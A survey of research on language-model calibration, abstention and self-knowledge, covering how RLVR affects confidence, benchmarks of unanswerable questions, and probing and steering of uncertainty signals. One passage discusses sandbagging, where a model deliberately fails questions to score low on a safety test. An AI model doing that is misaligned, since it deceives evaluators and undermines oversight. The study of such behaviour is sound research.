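Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B, with its long "thinking" mode turned off, on mathematics problems for about 120 steps. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and varied much less from answer to answer. They measured overconfidence with positive calibration error (PCE), which they define as ECE counted only over groups of answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy. The table gives averages over five sets of mostly competition mathematics problems.

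| | Accuracy | ECE | PCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, before | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token probabilities, after | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence, before | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence, after | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

Ma and colleagues describe this as a loss of calibration, but only the PCE of the token probabilities supports that. ECE fell for both kinds of confidence because accuracy rose by 11 points. ECE also fell in nine of ten comparisons on the same problem sets with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B.

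The fall in AUROC, which occurred on all five problem sets, is more troubling. After training, the model's stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Some of the fall may have occurred only because training removed the easily spotted errors. But training on right-or-wrong rewards does not always damage discrimination. On three programming tests, GRPO raised both accuracy and AUROC, with AUROC rising from 0.659 to 0.788 on one of them.

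The sizes of the changes are uncertain because some of the figures are inconsistent. PCE counts only some of the gaps that make up ECE, so it cannot exceed ECE, yet the table gives a PCE of 0.362 and an ECE of 0.248 for the same answers. At least one of these values cannot have come from the study's printed formula.

Ma and colleagues define a response's confidence as the product of all its token probabilities, but the figures they report are probably averages per token. For a 300-token solution to reach 0.88 under their definition, its tokens would need an average probability of about 0.9996, which is implausible for an untuned model. If the figures are per-token averages, they mostly reflect how predictable the wording of the whole solution is, and a rise from 0.88 to 0.98 is weak evidence of how sure the model is of its final answer.

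### Whether the reward forces the model onto one answer path

Ma and colleagues also argue that overconfidence follows from the reward itself. A path is one complete response, including all its reasoning. For a single problem, RLVR tries to maximize

J = Σ π(y), summed over all correct paths y

where π(y) is the probability that the model writes path y. J is a linear function of these probabilities, and a linear function over all possible probability distributions reaches its maximum at a corner, where one path has all the probability. They conclude that any optimal model puts 100% on a single correct path.

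That conclusion is too strong, because the reward allows collapse onto one path but doesn't require it, and other distributions can reach the same maximum. Suppose a problem has two correct paths and one wrong one. A model that splits its probability 50–50 between the correct paths has J = 1, and so does a model that splits it 90–10 or puts it all on one of them. According to the detailed proof in the study's appendix, every mixture of correct paths does equally well.

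Training could still move the model in that direction. In the simplest case, the model has one adjustable score for each path and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. Gradient ascent on J then changes log[π(A)/π(B)], for two correct paths A and B, at a rate proportional to

(π(A) − π(B)) · (1 − J)

The more common path becomes even more likely relative to the rarer one, because the model writes it more often and so training reinforces it more often. The effect fades as J approaches 1. How far a real model collapses will depend on how long training lasts and whether it includes a penalty for drift.

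A model that collapses completely onto a correct path is still perfectly calibrated if it gives 100% to an answer that is always right. Collapse may not change the model's confidence in its answer either. If a model has 100 equally likely ways of explaining that the answer is 42, and training leaves only one, the remaining explanation's probability rises from 1% to 100%, but the probability of answering 42 is 100% both before and after.

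The model becomes miscalibrated when the certainty it has learned carries over to questions it gets wrong. Ma and colleagues suggest that it does, because a model's probabilities change smoothly between similar questions, while the right answer can change abruptly. This is plausible, but they do not prove it.

The argument is stronger for questions that the model cannot tell apart. If the likelier answer has a 60% chance of being right, as in the earlier example, the model earns the most reward by giving that answer every time. Here, maximizing the reward does require certainty, even though the answer is wrong 40% of the time.

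### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

Training that never rewards "I don't know" might also teach models to answer questions that have no answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 20 datasets made up partly or wholly of unanswerable questions. Some of these questions have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others leave out a necessary fact. For example, one user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg/kg without giving the dog's weight. The researchers also removed the background information from mathematics and science problems and kept only the final question. Their main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Stating a caveat or pointing out the missing fact could count as abstaining. Another language model graded the responses and agreed with human annotators on 88% of a sample.

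Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, abstained 24% less on average than the instruct models they came from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B respectively. They were worse at abstaining even in mathematics and science, where their accuracy on answerable questions had improved, and they often made up facts missing from the question.

This comparison does not test RLVR directly, because both reasoning models learned by imitating other models' written reasoning. The intermediate versions of Tülu 3 give better evidence. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention improved in most categories during supervised tuning and DPO, then declined after RLVR. In Huang and colleagues' tests of the same lineage, however, confident errors increased at all three stages. A model can thus get better at noticing flawed questions while getting worse at noticing its own mistakes.

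When the researchers raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy rose, but abstention stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. DeepSeek R1 Distill showed the same trend, while results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The reasoning often contained expressions of doubt before the model gave a definite answer. A system prompt that described when to abstain increased abstention in both reasoning and ordinary models.

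Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind the metacognition survey, examined that doubt more closely in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*. They gave five reasoning models competition problems with missing or contradictory information and told them to write "I don't know" if a problem had no solution. The models did so for between 17% and 54% of the unsolvable problems. In other cases they invented a missing detail or went in circles until they ran out of tokens. When the researchers interrupted models that were going in circles and asked for an answer, the models correctly answered "I don't know" at some point in more than half of the cases. These models could often recognize the flaw but did not act on it.

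### Rewarding correct abstention and shorter reasoning

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) followed up on AbstentionBench by testing six pairs of reasoning and instruct models on questions from that benchmark and on school mathematics problems with one quantity removed. The prompt warned that information might be missing. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining than at answering, whereas the instruct models were better at abstaining. The reasoning models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to detect that information was missing, but they continued reasoning anyway.

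The researchers therefore designed a reward that favours stopping at that point:

r = 0.5 + 0.5 · accuracy − 0.5 · (n − k)/n

Accuracy is 1 for a right answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. If a model first mentions missing information in sentence 10 of 40 and then abstains correctly, the reward is 0.63. If it stops after 12 sentences instead, the reward is 0.92.

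They used GRPO to train four reasoning models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with this reward and with two simpler ones. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable.

| Reward | Abstention | Change in accuracy on answerable questions | Average reasoning on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 1,261 tokens |
| Accuracy only | Improved | −2 points | 1,170 tokens |
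| Accuracy and a length penalty | Improved | −9 points | 243 tokens |
| Accuracy and early stopping | Improved | −3 points | 591 tokens |

The study's abstract reports that the early-stopping reward improved abstention by 14.7% on average, while its results section reports a gain of 17.5 points. Reasoning became 44% shorter across both kinds of question.

The accuracy-only result is the most relevant to how RLVR affects self-knowledge. Abstention improved even though the algorithm was ordinary GRPO and the reward was still 1 or 0, because the training set contained many unanswerable questions and a correct abstention earned 1. Whether reinforcement learning suppresses abstention therefore depends on which responses the reward counts as right.

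These results may not transfer far, since the test questions came from the same benchmarks as the training questions, and the prompt contained the same warning. Noticing missing information is also a narrower skill than self-knowledge. Anyone can see that the dog's weight is missing, but a question about an obscure battle may include all the necessary information and still be beyond what a particular model knows. Rewarding abstention on such questions would require determining which ones each model cannot answer.

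### Better stated confidence in reasoning models

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts, all with about 32 billion parameters, on two sets of factual questions and four sets of harder multiple-choice questions. Each model reasoned about the question, assessed its confidence, and chose one of ten levels from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model had the better ECE, Brier score and AUROC.

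The count may be slightly wrong. The study reports identical results on all six question sets for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 with thinking turned on. One set of figures is probably a copying error, which would make six of the 36 comparisons unreliable.

Higher accuracy does not explain the advantage. On NonambigQA, a set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was right less often than its counterpart GLM-4 (57% against 64%), but its ECE was lower (0.209 against 0.246) and its AUROC higher (0.721 against 0.643).

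Two further experiments changed how models reasoned without changing their weights. One compared Qwen3's answers with its thinking mode on and off. The other gave three ordinary models a prompt with three examples of slow reasoning, in which a reasoning model considered alternatives and corrected itself. The Qwen3 figures come from a test in which models stated their confidence only in words, which avoids the duplicated results.

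| | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA | AUROC, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, thinking off → on | 0.169 → 0.079 | 0.673 → 0.778 | 0.370 → 0.246 | 0.600 → 0.710 |
| Qwen2.5, ordinary → slow | 0.135 → 0.091 | 0.714 → 0.784 | 0.309 → 0.269 | 0.658 → 0.696 |
| GLM-4, ordinary → slow | 0.150 → 0.029 | 0.631 → 0.796 | 0.338 → 0.126 | 0.573 → 0.715 |
| EXAONE 3.5, ordinary → slow | 0.118 → 0.096 | 0.712 → 0.798 | 0.326 → 0.279 | 0.670 → 0.759 |

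Every figure improved, while accuracy never changed by more than 3 points. The baseline for the slow-reasoning prompts is somewhat weak, because these models usually did better when they gave their answer and confidence in one step than in the two steps used here. Slow reasoning still beat the one-step results in 17 of 18 comparisons of ECE, Brier score and AUROC.

Yoon and colleagues then edited the reasoning of DeepSeek R1 Distill to find out which parts helped. On TriviaQA, the original reasoning gave an ECE of 0.042 and an AUROC of 0.782. Removing the alternatives and corrections raised ECE to 0.161 and lowered AUROC to 0.734. Deleting phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" worsened ECE to 0.109 but improved AUROC to 0.837. Hedging apparently lowered the model's overall confidence to a suitable level, while the information about which answers were right came from elsewhere. Removing the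 part where the model explicitly assessed its confidence made little difference.

Longer reasoning did not reliably bring further improvement, and the reasoning models still seldom stated a confidence below 55%. Their calibration advantage also depended on the answer format. When models had to give a number instead of choosing a confidence level, three of the four reasoning models had a slightly or clearly higher ECE on NonambigQA than their non-reasoning counterparts. All four still had a higher AUROC on both factual datasets. The gain in discrimination is therefore more robust than the gain in calibration, and it is the one that would help a user find errors.

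### Separating the reward from the reasoning

The slow-reasoning prompts leave the model's weights alone, so the gains they produce show that reasoning at answer time can improve stated confidence. To measure the effect of the reward, the model has to answer in the same way before and after RLVR. Ma and colleagues come close to this comparison. They kept thinking mode off both times, and the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.609 to 0.532. Tülu 3's confident errors also rose after RLVR, and its answers were only a few tokens long, so this result also comes from a model that was not reasoning at length. Under that condition, training on right-or-wrong rewards can make a model's confidence less informative.

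This does not necessarily happen in a model that already reasons. Yoon and colleagues tested OR1-Preview, a version of DeepSeek R1 Distill trained further with RLVR. Its AUROC was higher than R1 Distill's on four of the six question sets and lower on the two mathematical ones, and no difference was larger than 0.06. ECE rose slightly on the two factual sets and fell on the other four. These changes are small, and on factual questions they are much smaller than the effect of turning thinking on in Qwen3.

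The favourable results also depend on asking the model for its confidence. DeepSeek R1 Distill models did well in Yoon and colleagues' tests, where the prompt requested a confidence level, and badly on AbstentionBench, where they had to express doubt without being asked. Some models in Yoon and colleagues' tests so rarely assessed their confidence unprompted that the researchers had to insert a sentence to make them do it. Results also depend on how confidence is measured. When Nakkiran and colleagues measured it by repeated sampling, they found that step-by-step reasoning made base models underconfident. Long reasoning can thus give a model a better basis for stating its confidence, but rewarding only right answers gives it no incentive to report doubt when nobody asks.

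## Whether newer and stronger models predict their own success better

If self-knowledge came with general capability, newer and stronger models should be better at predicting which tasks they will complete. The evidence is mixed. In the most direct test, which used programming tasks, capability made little difference in two of the three model families. Newer models did somewhat better in a game about science and general knowledge. Results from 2026 differ widely between models of similar strength.

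### Predicting success on programming tasks

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments. The first tested models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families on 1,140 short Python tasks. Each model estimated its chance of solving a task in one attempt, without first solving it. The prompt warned that failing after predicting success would have serious consequences. The model attempted the task in a separate run. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning so that reasoning models couldn't solve the task before giving an estimate.

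Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved, though most did better than chance at separating tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. In the Llama and GPT families, neither overconfidence nor AUROC improved steadily with general capability. In the Claude family, overconfidence fell at each step up in capability and AUROC tended to rise. But AUROC started low in that family, and most Claude models still scored below several Llama and GPT models on it.

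### Deciding which jobs to accept

In the second experiment, a model played a software contractor and received nine job offers in a row. For each offer, it estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. On accepted jobs, it earned $1 if its code worked and lost $1 if it failed. Earlier offers and results stayed in the prompt, so it could learn from them. Half the tasks were within its ability, so accepting every offer would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the tasks it could do would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

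Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective, accepting about half the time by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn much more. GPT-4.1 barely changed its success estimates or its choices, and its profit stayed near zero. More capable models generally learned better, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models. Every model's average estimate stayed above 50%, even after repeated failures.

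The extra profit came mostly from declining more offers, since AUROC improved only slightly in most models and not at all in Sonnet 3.5. The average profit per offer, in dollars, is

½ · (share of solvable tasks accepted − share of unsolvable tasks accepted)

For example, a hypothetical model with an AUROC of 0.77 might accept 98% of solvable tasks and 84% of unsolvable ones, earning 7 cents per offer. With a stricter threshold, it might accept 70% of solvable tasks and 30% of unsolvable ones, earning 20 cents per offer with the same ability to tell the two apart.

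The choice of tasks limits what this experiment shows about self-knowledge. The solvable tasks were ones all the original models had solved, and the unsolvable tasks were ones they had all failed. As in Kadavath and colleagues' 2022 experiments, a model could therefore do well just by recognizing which tasks are hard for every model.

### Rational choices based on inflated estimates

A model could lose money because its estimates are wrong or because its decisions don't follow them. To find out which, Barkan and colleagues looked for a threshold estimate above which each model accepted offers, and let that threshold vary with the model's earnings so far. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all the decisions.

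They then calculated how each model would have to value money for its thresholds to make sense. If p is the threshold at earnings w, accepting and declining must be equally attractive there:

p · u(w + 1) + (1 − p) · u(w − 1) = u(w)

Here u is the value the model places on its earnings. A threshold of 70% means that losing a dollar matters about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as much as gaining one. All the models showed some risk aversion of this kind.

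Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models chose roughly rationally given their own estimates, so their poor choices came from inaccurate estimates. Suppose a model estimates an 85% chance of success on a task where its true chance is 50%. Accepting the task is sensible by that estimate, which implies average earnings of 70 cents, but the true average is zero.

The test of rationality is weaker than it sounds. Rearranging the equation gives

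u(w + 1) − u(w) = ((1 − p) / p) · (u(w) − u(w − 1))

so any threshold between 0 and 100% produces a model that prefers more money to less. That part of the test could not fail. Consistent use of a threshold could have failed, but a model that accepts almost everything passes easily. Each model also wrote its estimate just before its decision in the same reply, which may have encouraged the two to agree.

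The models' caution also hid some of the harm from their overconfidence. The prompt told them to maximize profit, which meant accepting any task with more than a 50% chance of success. The models set a higher threshold, which helped because they overestimated their chances. A model can therefore make better decisions without understanding its abilities any better.

Barkan and colleagues point out that overconfidence could also make it harder for a model to hide its abilities. A model aiming for a low score on a safety test would have to predict which questions it could answer. If it overestimated its ability, it would fail some questions on purpose and others by accident, and score well below its target.

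### Updating an estimate during a long task

The third experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which a model fixes a reported problem in an existing software project. Ten OpenAI and Claude models could each use up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command. After every call, they estimated their chance of eventual success, and they did so once more after submitting their work.

All the Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became substantially less overconfident. AUROC was significantly higher after submission than after the first call in four of the ten models, all from OpenAI. In the Sonnet models, AUROC rose at first and then fell below its starting level, because their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would complete and then rose gradually on tasks they would fail. In several of them, AUROC recovered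 when they reflected on their finished work.

The reasoning models predicted their own success no better than the other models, and sometimes worse. This differs from Yoon and colleagues' results, probably because their models rated answers to short questions after reasoning about them, while the models here had to predict the result of many steps they had not yet taken.

*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a more mixed pattern in eight multimodal models doing household tasks in a simulator. The simulator sometimes made an action fail or undid something the model had already achieved. As a task went on, the models' forecasts of the final result became more accurate, but they increasingly overestimated how much they had already done. They often reported progress when nothing had changed, and they missed setbacks. Forecasting gets easier as less of the task remains, so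 better forecasts do not mean that a model is monitoring its work well.

### Handing questions to a teammate

A model's stated percentages may partly reflect how it habitually expresses confidence. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, therefore tested self-knowledge through choices alone. In the Delegate Game, a model is shown how well a teammate did on earlier questions, then either answers each new question or passes it to the teammate. The aim is to maximize the team's correct answers. A model that can predict its own success should answer the questions it is likely to get right and pass on the rest.

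Ackerman tested 17 models on four sets of questions. The main measure was the correlation between whether a model kept a question and whether it had answered that question correctly beforehand, controlling for visible signs of difficulty such as topic and length. The highest correlation was 0.3, out of a possible 1. Newer models generally scored higher, and this trend was statistically significant on three of the four sets.

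However, two of the newest models, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 with thinking turned off, did poorly. OpenAI's models tended to answer too many questions themselves, GPT-5 most of all. Some models handed over too few questions even when the teammate had a perfect record. A low score may therefore mean a model detects its uncertainty but does not act on it.

Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 chose well enough for its team to outscore both members working alone, by 5.4 percentage points on graduate-level science questions and 8.6 on short factual ones. An earlier report on the game, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, also found large differences between developers. Relative to their general capability, Claude models did well and Gemini models did badly. GPT-4.1 did worse than the older GPT-4o.

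These results give more support than Barkan and colleagues' to the idea that self-knowledge grows with capability, but the effect is weak and has clear exceptions. Ackerman suggests that post-training may explain some of the differences between equally capable models.

### Two medical studies

Larger GPT-5 models appeared better calibrated than smaller ones in a June 2026 medical study, *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026). The study asked six models 2,000 multiple-choice questions from 20 specialties and had them rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The last column gives the expected calibration error (ECE) that a model with the same accuracy would have if it reported 98% confidence in every answer.

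| | Accuracy | ECE | ECE at a constant 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 | 0.094 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 | 0.069 |
| GPT-5 mini | 88.6% | 0.091 | 0.094 |
| GPT-5 nano | 84.6% | 0.092 | 0.134 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 | 0.076 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 | 0.123 |

The improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 need not reflect better self-knowledge, because a model that was always 98% confident would improve about as much from higher accuracy alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 nano did clearly better than they would have by always stating the same confidence, while Gemini 2.5 was accurate but overconfident. Average ECE also varied by subject, from 0.041 for skin diseases to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. The study did not report AUROC.

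*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (August 2026) measured discrimination using 45 invented patients, each presented with three different prompts. The models decided whether a patient's cognitive problems came from probable Alzheimer-type disease or from depression. In the main run, GPT-4.1 nano was right in 93.5% of the 108 trials that had a correct answer, and its AUROC was 0.876. A comparison of five models gave slightly different figures for GPT-4.1 nano.

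| | Accuracy | Errors in 108 trials | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 94.4% | 6 | 0.873 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96.3% | 4 | 0.786 |
| GPT-5 nano | 71.3% | 31 | 0.644 |
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 6 | 0.919 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 0 | Undefined |

AUROC did not rise steadily from one GPT version to the next, but values based on four or six errors are very uncertain. All seven errors in the main run were in trials with moderate evidence of Alzheimer-type disease. Five of them were in the nine trials that also included conflicting signs of depression. In those nine trials, which covered only three invented patients, the model was right 44% of the time with an average confidence of 73%.

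The same model, GPT-4.1 nano, had an AUROC of only 0.582 on MetaMedQA, the medical exam with unanswerable questions. The difference between its scores on the two tests is larger than the difference between any two models in the table.

### Changing accuracy without changing the model

Sampling temperature controls how often a model chooses less likely tokens. Raising it usually causes more errors without changing what the model has learned. Cacioli collected 224,000 answers from four models at seven temperatures to test whether accuracy and the usefulness of a model's confidence change together.

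On TriviaQA, accuracy fell in all four models as the temperature rose. But between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0, the share of uncertainty about correctness that confidence removed varied by less than 3 percentage points in three of them. In the fourth, the base version of Llama 3 8B, it varied by about 10 points, and confidence became more informative as accuracy fell. Accuracy and the usefulness of confidence can therefore change separately. The experiment is weaker evidence about stronger models, because adding randomness to a model's answers is different from giving it less knowledge.

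### Results from 2026

A much stronger model still greatly overestimated itself on unsolved mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. After they removed problems that were already solved or unclear, 87 remained. The model predicted an average success rate of 61.7%, or about 54 conjectures, but settled nine (10.3%).

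| Predicted chance | Conjectures | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The AUROC was 0.714, so the estimates would have helped a mathematician decide which problems to try first. This figure is uncertain because there were only nine successes, some of which relied on the same argument. The selection of problems also exaggerates the overconfidence, because only problems with estimates above 50% made the list. A model whose estimates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low would therefore pick mainly problems it had overestimated.

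Some results suggest that stronger models predict their own success better. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models predicted whether they would complete tasks in a computer terminal. On one benchmark, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 points, compared with 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. These overestimates were 2 to 3 points larger on a harder benchmark. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) also found that overconfidence decreased with model size on standard tasks. Models' estimates of how much effort a task would take predicted success better than their stated confidence did.

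The clearest recent improvement is in abstention. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Its hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it failed to answer correctly. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported in November that even the leading models gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones.

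By June 2026, hallucination rates varied widely between models. *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a blog post citing figures from Artificial Analysis, lists 28% for GLM-5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 86% for GPT-5.5 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 were both stronger overall than GLM-5.2, but declined less often when they didn't know the answer. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard that spring, at 57%. Combined with its hallucination rate, this implies that it answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and declined only 6%.

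The lowest rate on a later Artificial Analysis leaderboard was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declined nearly everything.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a more impressive result, a hallucination rate of 4.2%. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported in November 2026, before the model's release, that this was the lowest rate of any model that answered at least 45% of questions correctly. If the rate has its usual meaning, the model answered at most 2.3% of all questions wrongly, and at least 95% of the answers it gave were right. A model can therefore know a great deal and still decline most questions it would get wrong, though it may also decline some it could have answered. The figure is not directly comparable with those from June, because Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test in October, removing questions that were public or had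 become too easy.

### Why model generations cannot isolate fine-tuning

A new generation of models may differ from the last in size, pretraining data and post-training, so comparing the two cannot show which change affected self-knowledge. If self-knowledge stays flat, better pretraining might have improved it while heavier reinforcement learning made it worse. If it improves, the gain might come from training aimed directly at self-knowledge. Ackerman notes that developers may have taught some models which types of question they handle badly. That kind of improvement would look like a benefit of general capability, but it would support the view that self-knowledge needs its own training.

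Comparing only models with similar accuracy would not solve the problem. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* reports that the calibration of such models can differ greatly depending on where their ability comes from. Models with partial or outdated knowledge of a subject were much more overconfident than models with no knowledge of it or models that worked from supplied evidence.

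A better comparison tests the same model before and after tuning. Cacioli's study includes the base and instruct versions of Llama 3 8B. Post-training made this model considerably more accurate but did not make its confidence consistently more informative. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 47.8% to 58.4%, but AUROC fell slightly, from 0.847 to 0.833. The share of uncertainty about correctness that the model's confidence removed fell from 30.0% to 26.3% on TriviaQA and rose slightly, from 14.5% to 15.7%, on a second question set.

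## Whether fine-tuning erases the uncertainty signal or stops it being reported

A tuned model that states 95% confidence in right and wrong answers alike may have lost its uncertainty signal, so that nothing in its activations separates answers it knows from guesses. Or the signal may still exist, but the process that writes the confidence figure doesn't use it. If the signal still exists, the repair only requires reading it from the activations. Otherwise, a replacement has to come from somewhere else, such as another model.

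The two explanations predict different results for three tests of a tuned model.

| Test | If the signal is lost | If the signal is unreported |
|---|---|---|
| Training a probe to predict which answers are right | Much worse than on the base model | About as good as on the base model |
| Steering, which adds a direction to the model's activations | Raises or lowers confidence on all questions alike | Can match confidence to accuracy question by question, guided by the model's own activations |
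| Retraining the model to state its confidence | Needs a lot of data and fails on new subjects | Needs little data and carries over to new subjects |

No single test is decisive. A probe may have learned from its labeled examples only which topics are hard. If steering the activations changes the model's stated confidence, something in them controls that confidence, but it may be unrelated to accuracy.

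### Directions that survive tuning

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found that tuning barely changes a model's internal representation of truth. They gave Llama 3.1 8B simple statements, such as that a city is in a certain country, and subtracted its average activations on false statements from those on true ones to get a "truthfulness direction". A probe built from the base model's direction classified statements in the instruct version with 81% to 99% accuracy on six test sets, never more than 2.3 points below a probe built from the instruct version.

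The same method can detect a change. Adding the instruct model's own "refusal direction" made it refuse every harmless request, but adding the base model's made it refuse only 8%. The evidence is limited because the researchers supplied the statements. A model may recognize a false statement about a city and still miss an error in its own answer, which it presumably gave because it seemed true.

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar measured how often models solved each question in 50 attempts, then trained a probe to predict that rate from each model's activations. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy. A second probe predicted the model's stated confidence, and the two probes relied on almost unrelated directions. So even before any tuning, the model had a usable accuracy signal that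 its stated confidence largely did not reflect.

To build a steering direction, they asked each base model to rate its confidence under 11 prompts that encouraged anything from great caution to great certainty. For each question, they subtracted the average activations for low ratings from the average for high ratings, then averaged these differences over questions. They added the resulting directions to the instruct versions at different strengths. The table shows the average confidence the instruct models stated.

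| Steering strength | −0.75 | −0.50 | 0 | +0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 38.6% | 75.5% | 88.4% | 98.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 11.4% | 39.2% | 87.8% | 95.8% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 37.6% | 46.7% | 63.2% | 90.2% |

Miao and Ungar suggest that instruct models are overconfident because they fail to report a signal they still have. But the direction that survived tuning controls the model's stated confidence, while a different direction tracks accuracy, so this experiment alone cannot show that the accuracy signal also survived.

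They then used steering to improve calibration. The accuracy probe predicted the chance of success on each question, and they chose the steering strength that would produce that figure on average. The table gives results on competition mathematics problems.

| | ECE, unsteered → steered | Brier score, unsteered → steered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 → 0.037 | 0.084 → 0.024 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 → 0.033 | 0.159 → 0.021 |
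| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 → 0.107 | 0.167 → 0.035 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) fell to between a tenth and a third of its former value. The Brier scores look very low because they compare confidence with the success rate over 50 attempts, not with a single right or wrong answer, so they are not comparable with those from other studies.

These results are listed under the names of the base models, so they don't show that steering restores calibration in a fine-tuned model. The calibration also comes mostly from the probe, which learns from graded answers which questions the model will solve. Steering makes the model state the probe's estimate, so a program that printed the estimate next to the answer would be just as well calibrated.

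*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to the components that produce a model's stated confidence. In two instruction-tuned models, it links inflated confidence to a small set of attention heads and feed-forward blocks, mostly in the middle and later layers. Intervening on them while the model ran improved calibration substantially. Du and colleagues had examined whether changes in token probabilities came from "entropy neurons", which spread or sharpen a model's probabilities without changing its top choice. Base and tuned models had mostly the same entropy neurons, so these neurons do not explain the difference.

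### BaseCal: recovering the base model's confidence

BaseCal, the method that Tan and colleagues published in January 2026, replaces a tuned model's confidence with an estimate of what its base model's would have been. It needs no marked answers, and the tuned model still writes the answer. In the simpler version, re-evaluation, the base model reads the question and the tuned model's answer, and the confidence is the average probability it gives to the answer's tokens:

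confidence = (1/T) · Σₜ P_base(yₜ | question, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer and yₜ is the token at position t.

Re-evaluation shows that the base model has the signal, but not that the tuned model kept it. The projection version is a better test of that. Tan and colleagues ran both models on the same text and trained a linear map from the tuned model's final hidden states to the base model's. They then passed the tuned model's hidden states through the map and the base model's output layer to get probabilities. Because they no longer ran the rest of the base model, any information about a particular question had to come from the tuned model.

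The table shows average ECE for the instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Olmo 2 7B. Temperature scaling, unlike BaseCal, uses answers marked as right or wrong.

| | Tuned model's own probabilities | Re-evaluation | Projection | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| MMLU | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| WebQuestions | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
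| Natural Questions | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| SQuAD | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

Projection recovered most of what re-evaluation did. It also worked after each stage of Olmo 2's tuning, with an ECE on TriviaQA of 0.058 after supervised tuning, 0.027 after DPO and 0.031 after RLVR. A map trained on one set of questions worked about equally well on others, whereas temperature scaling got worse by 0.089 on average when the question set changed. But on the last three sets in the table, even the base model's confidence was far too high.

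The Brier scores suggest that projection sometimes restores confidence's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, as well as lowering ECE. Lowering confidence everywhere could reduce ECE without restoring that ability. When two sets of confidence figures for the same answers are about equally well calibrated, the set with the lower Brier score separates right from wrong answers better. For Llama on MMLU, temperature scaling and re-evaluation had similar ECEs (0.031 and 0.038) but Brier scores of 0.202 and 0.147. Projection's Brier score was 0.150, so the tuned model's hidden states still held information that its output probabilities did not show.

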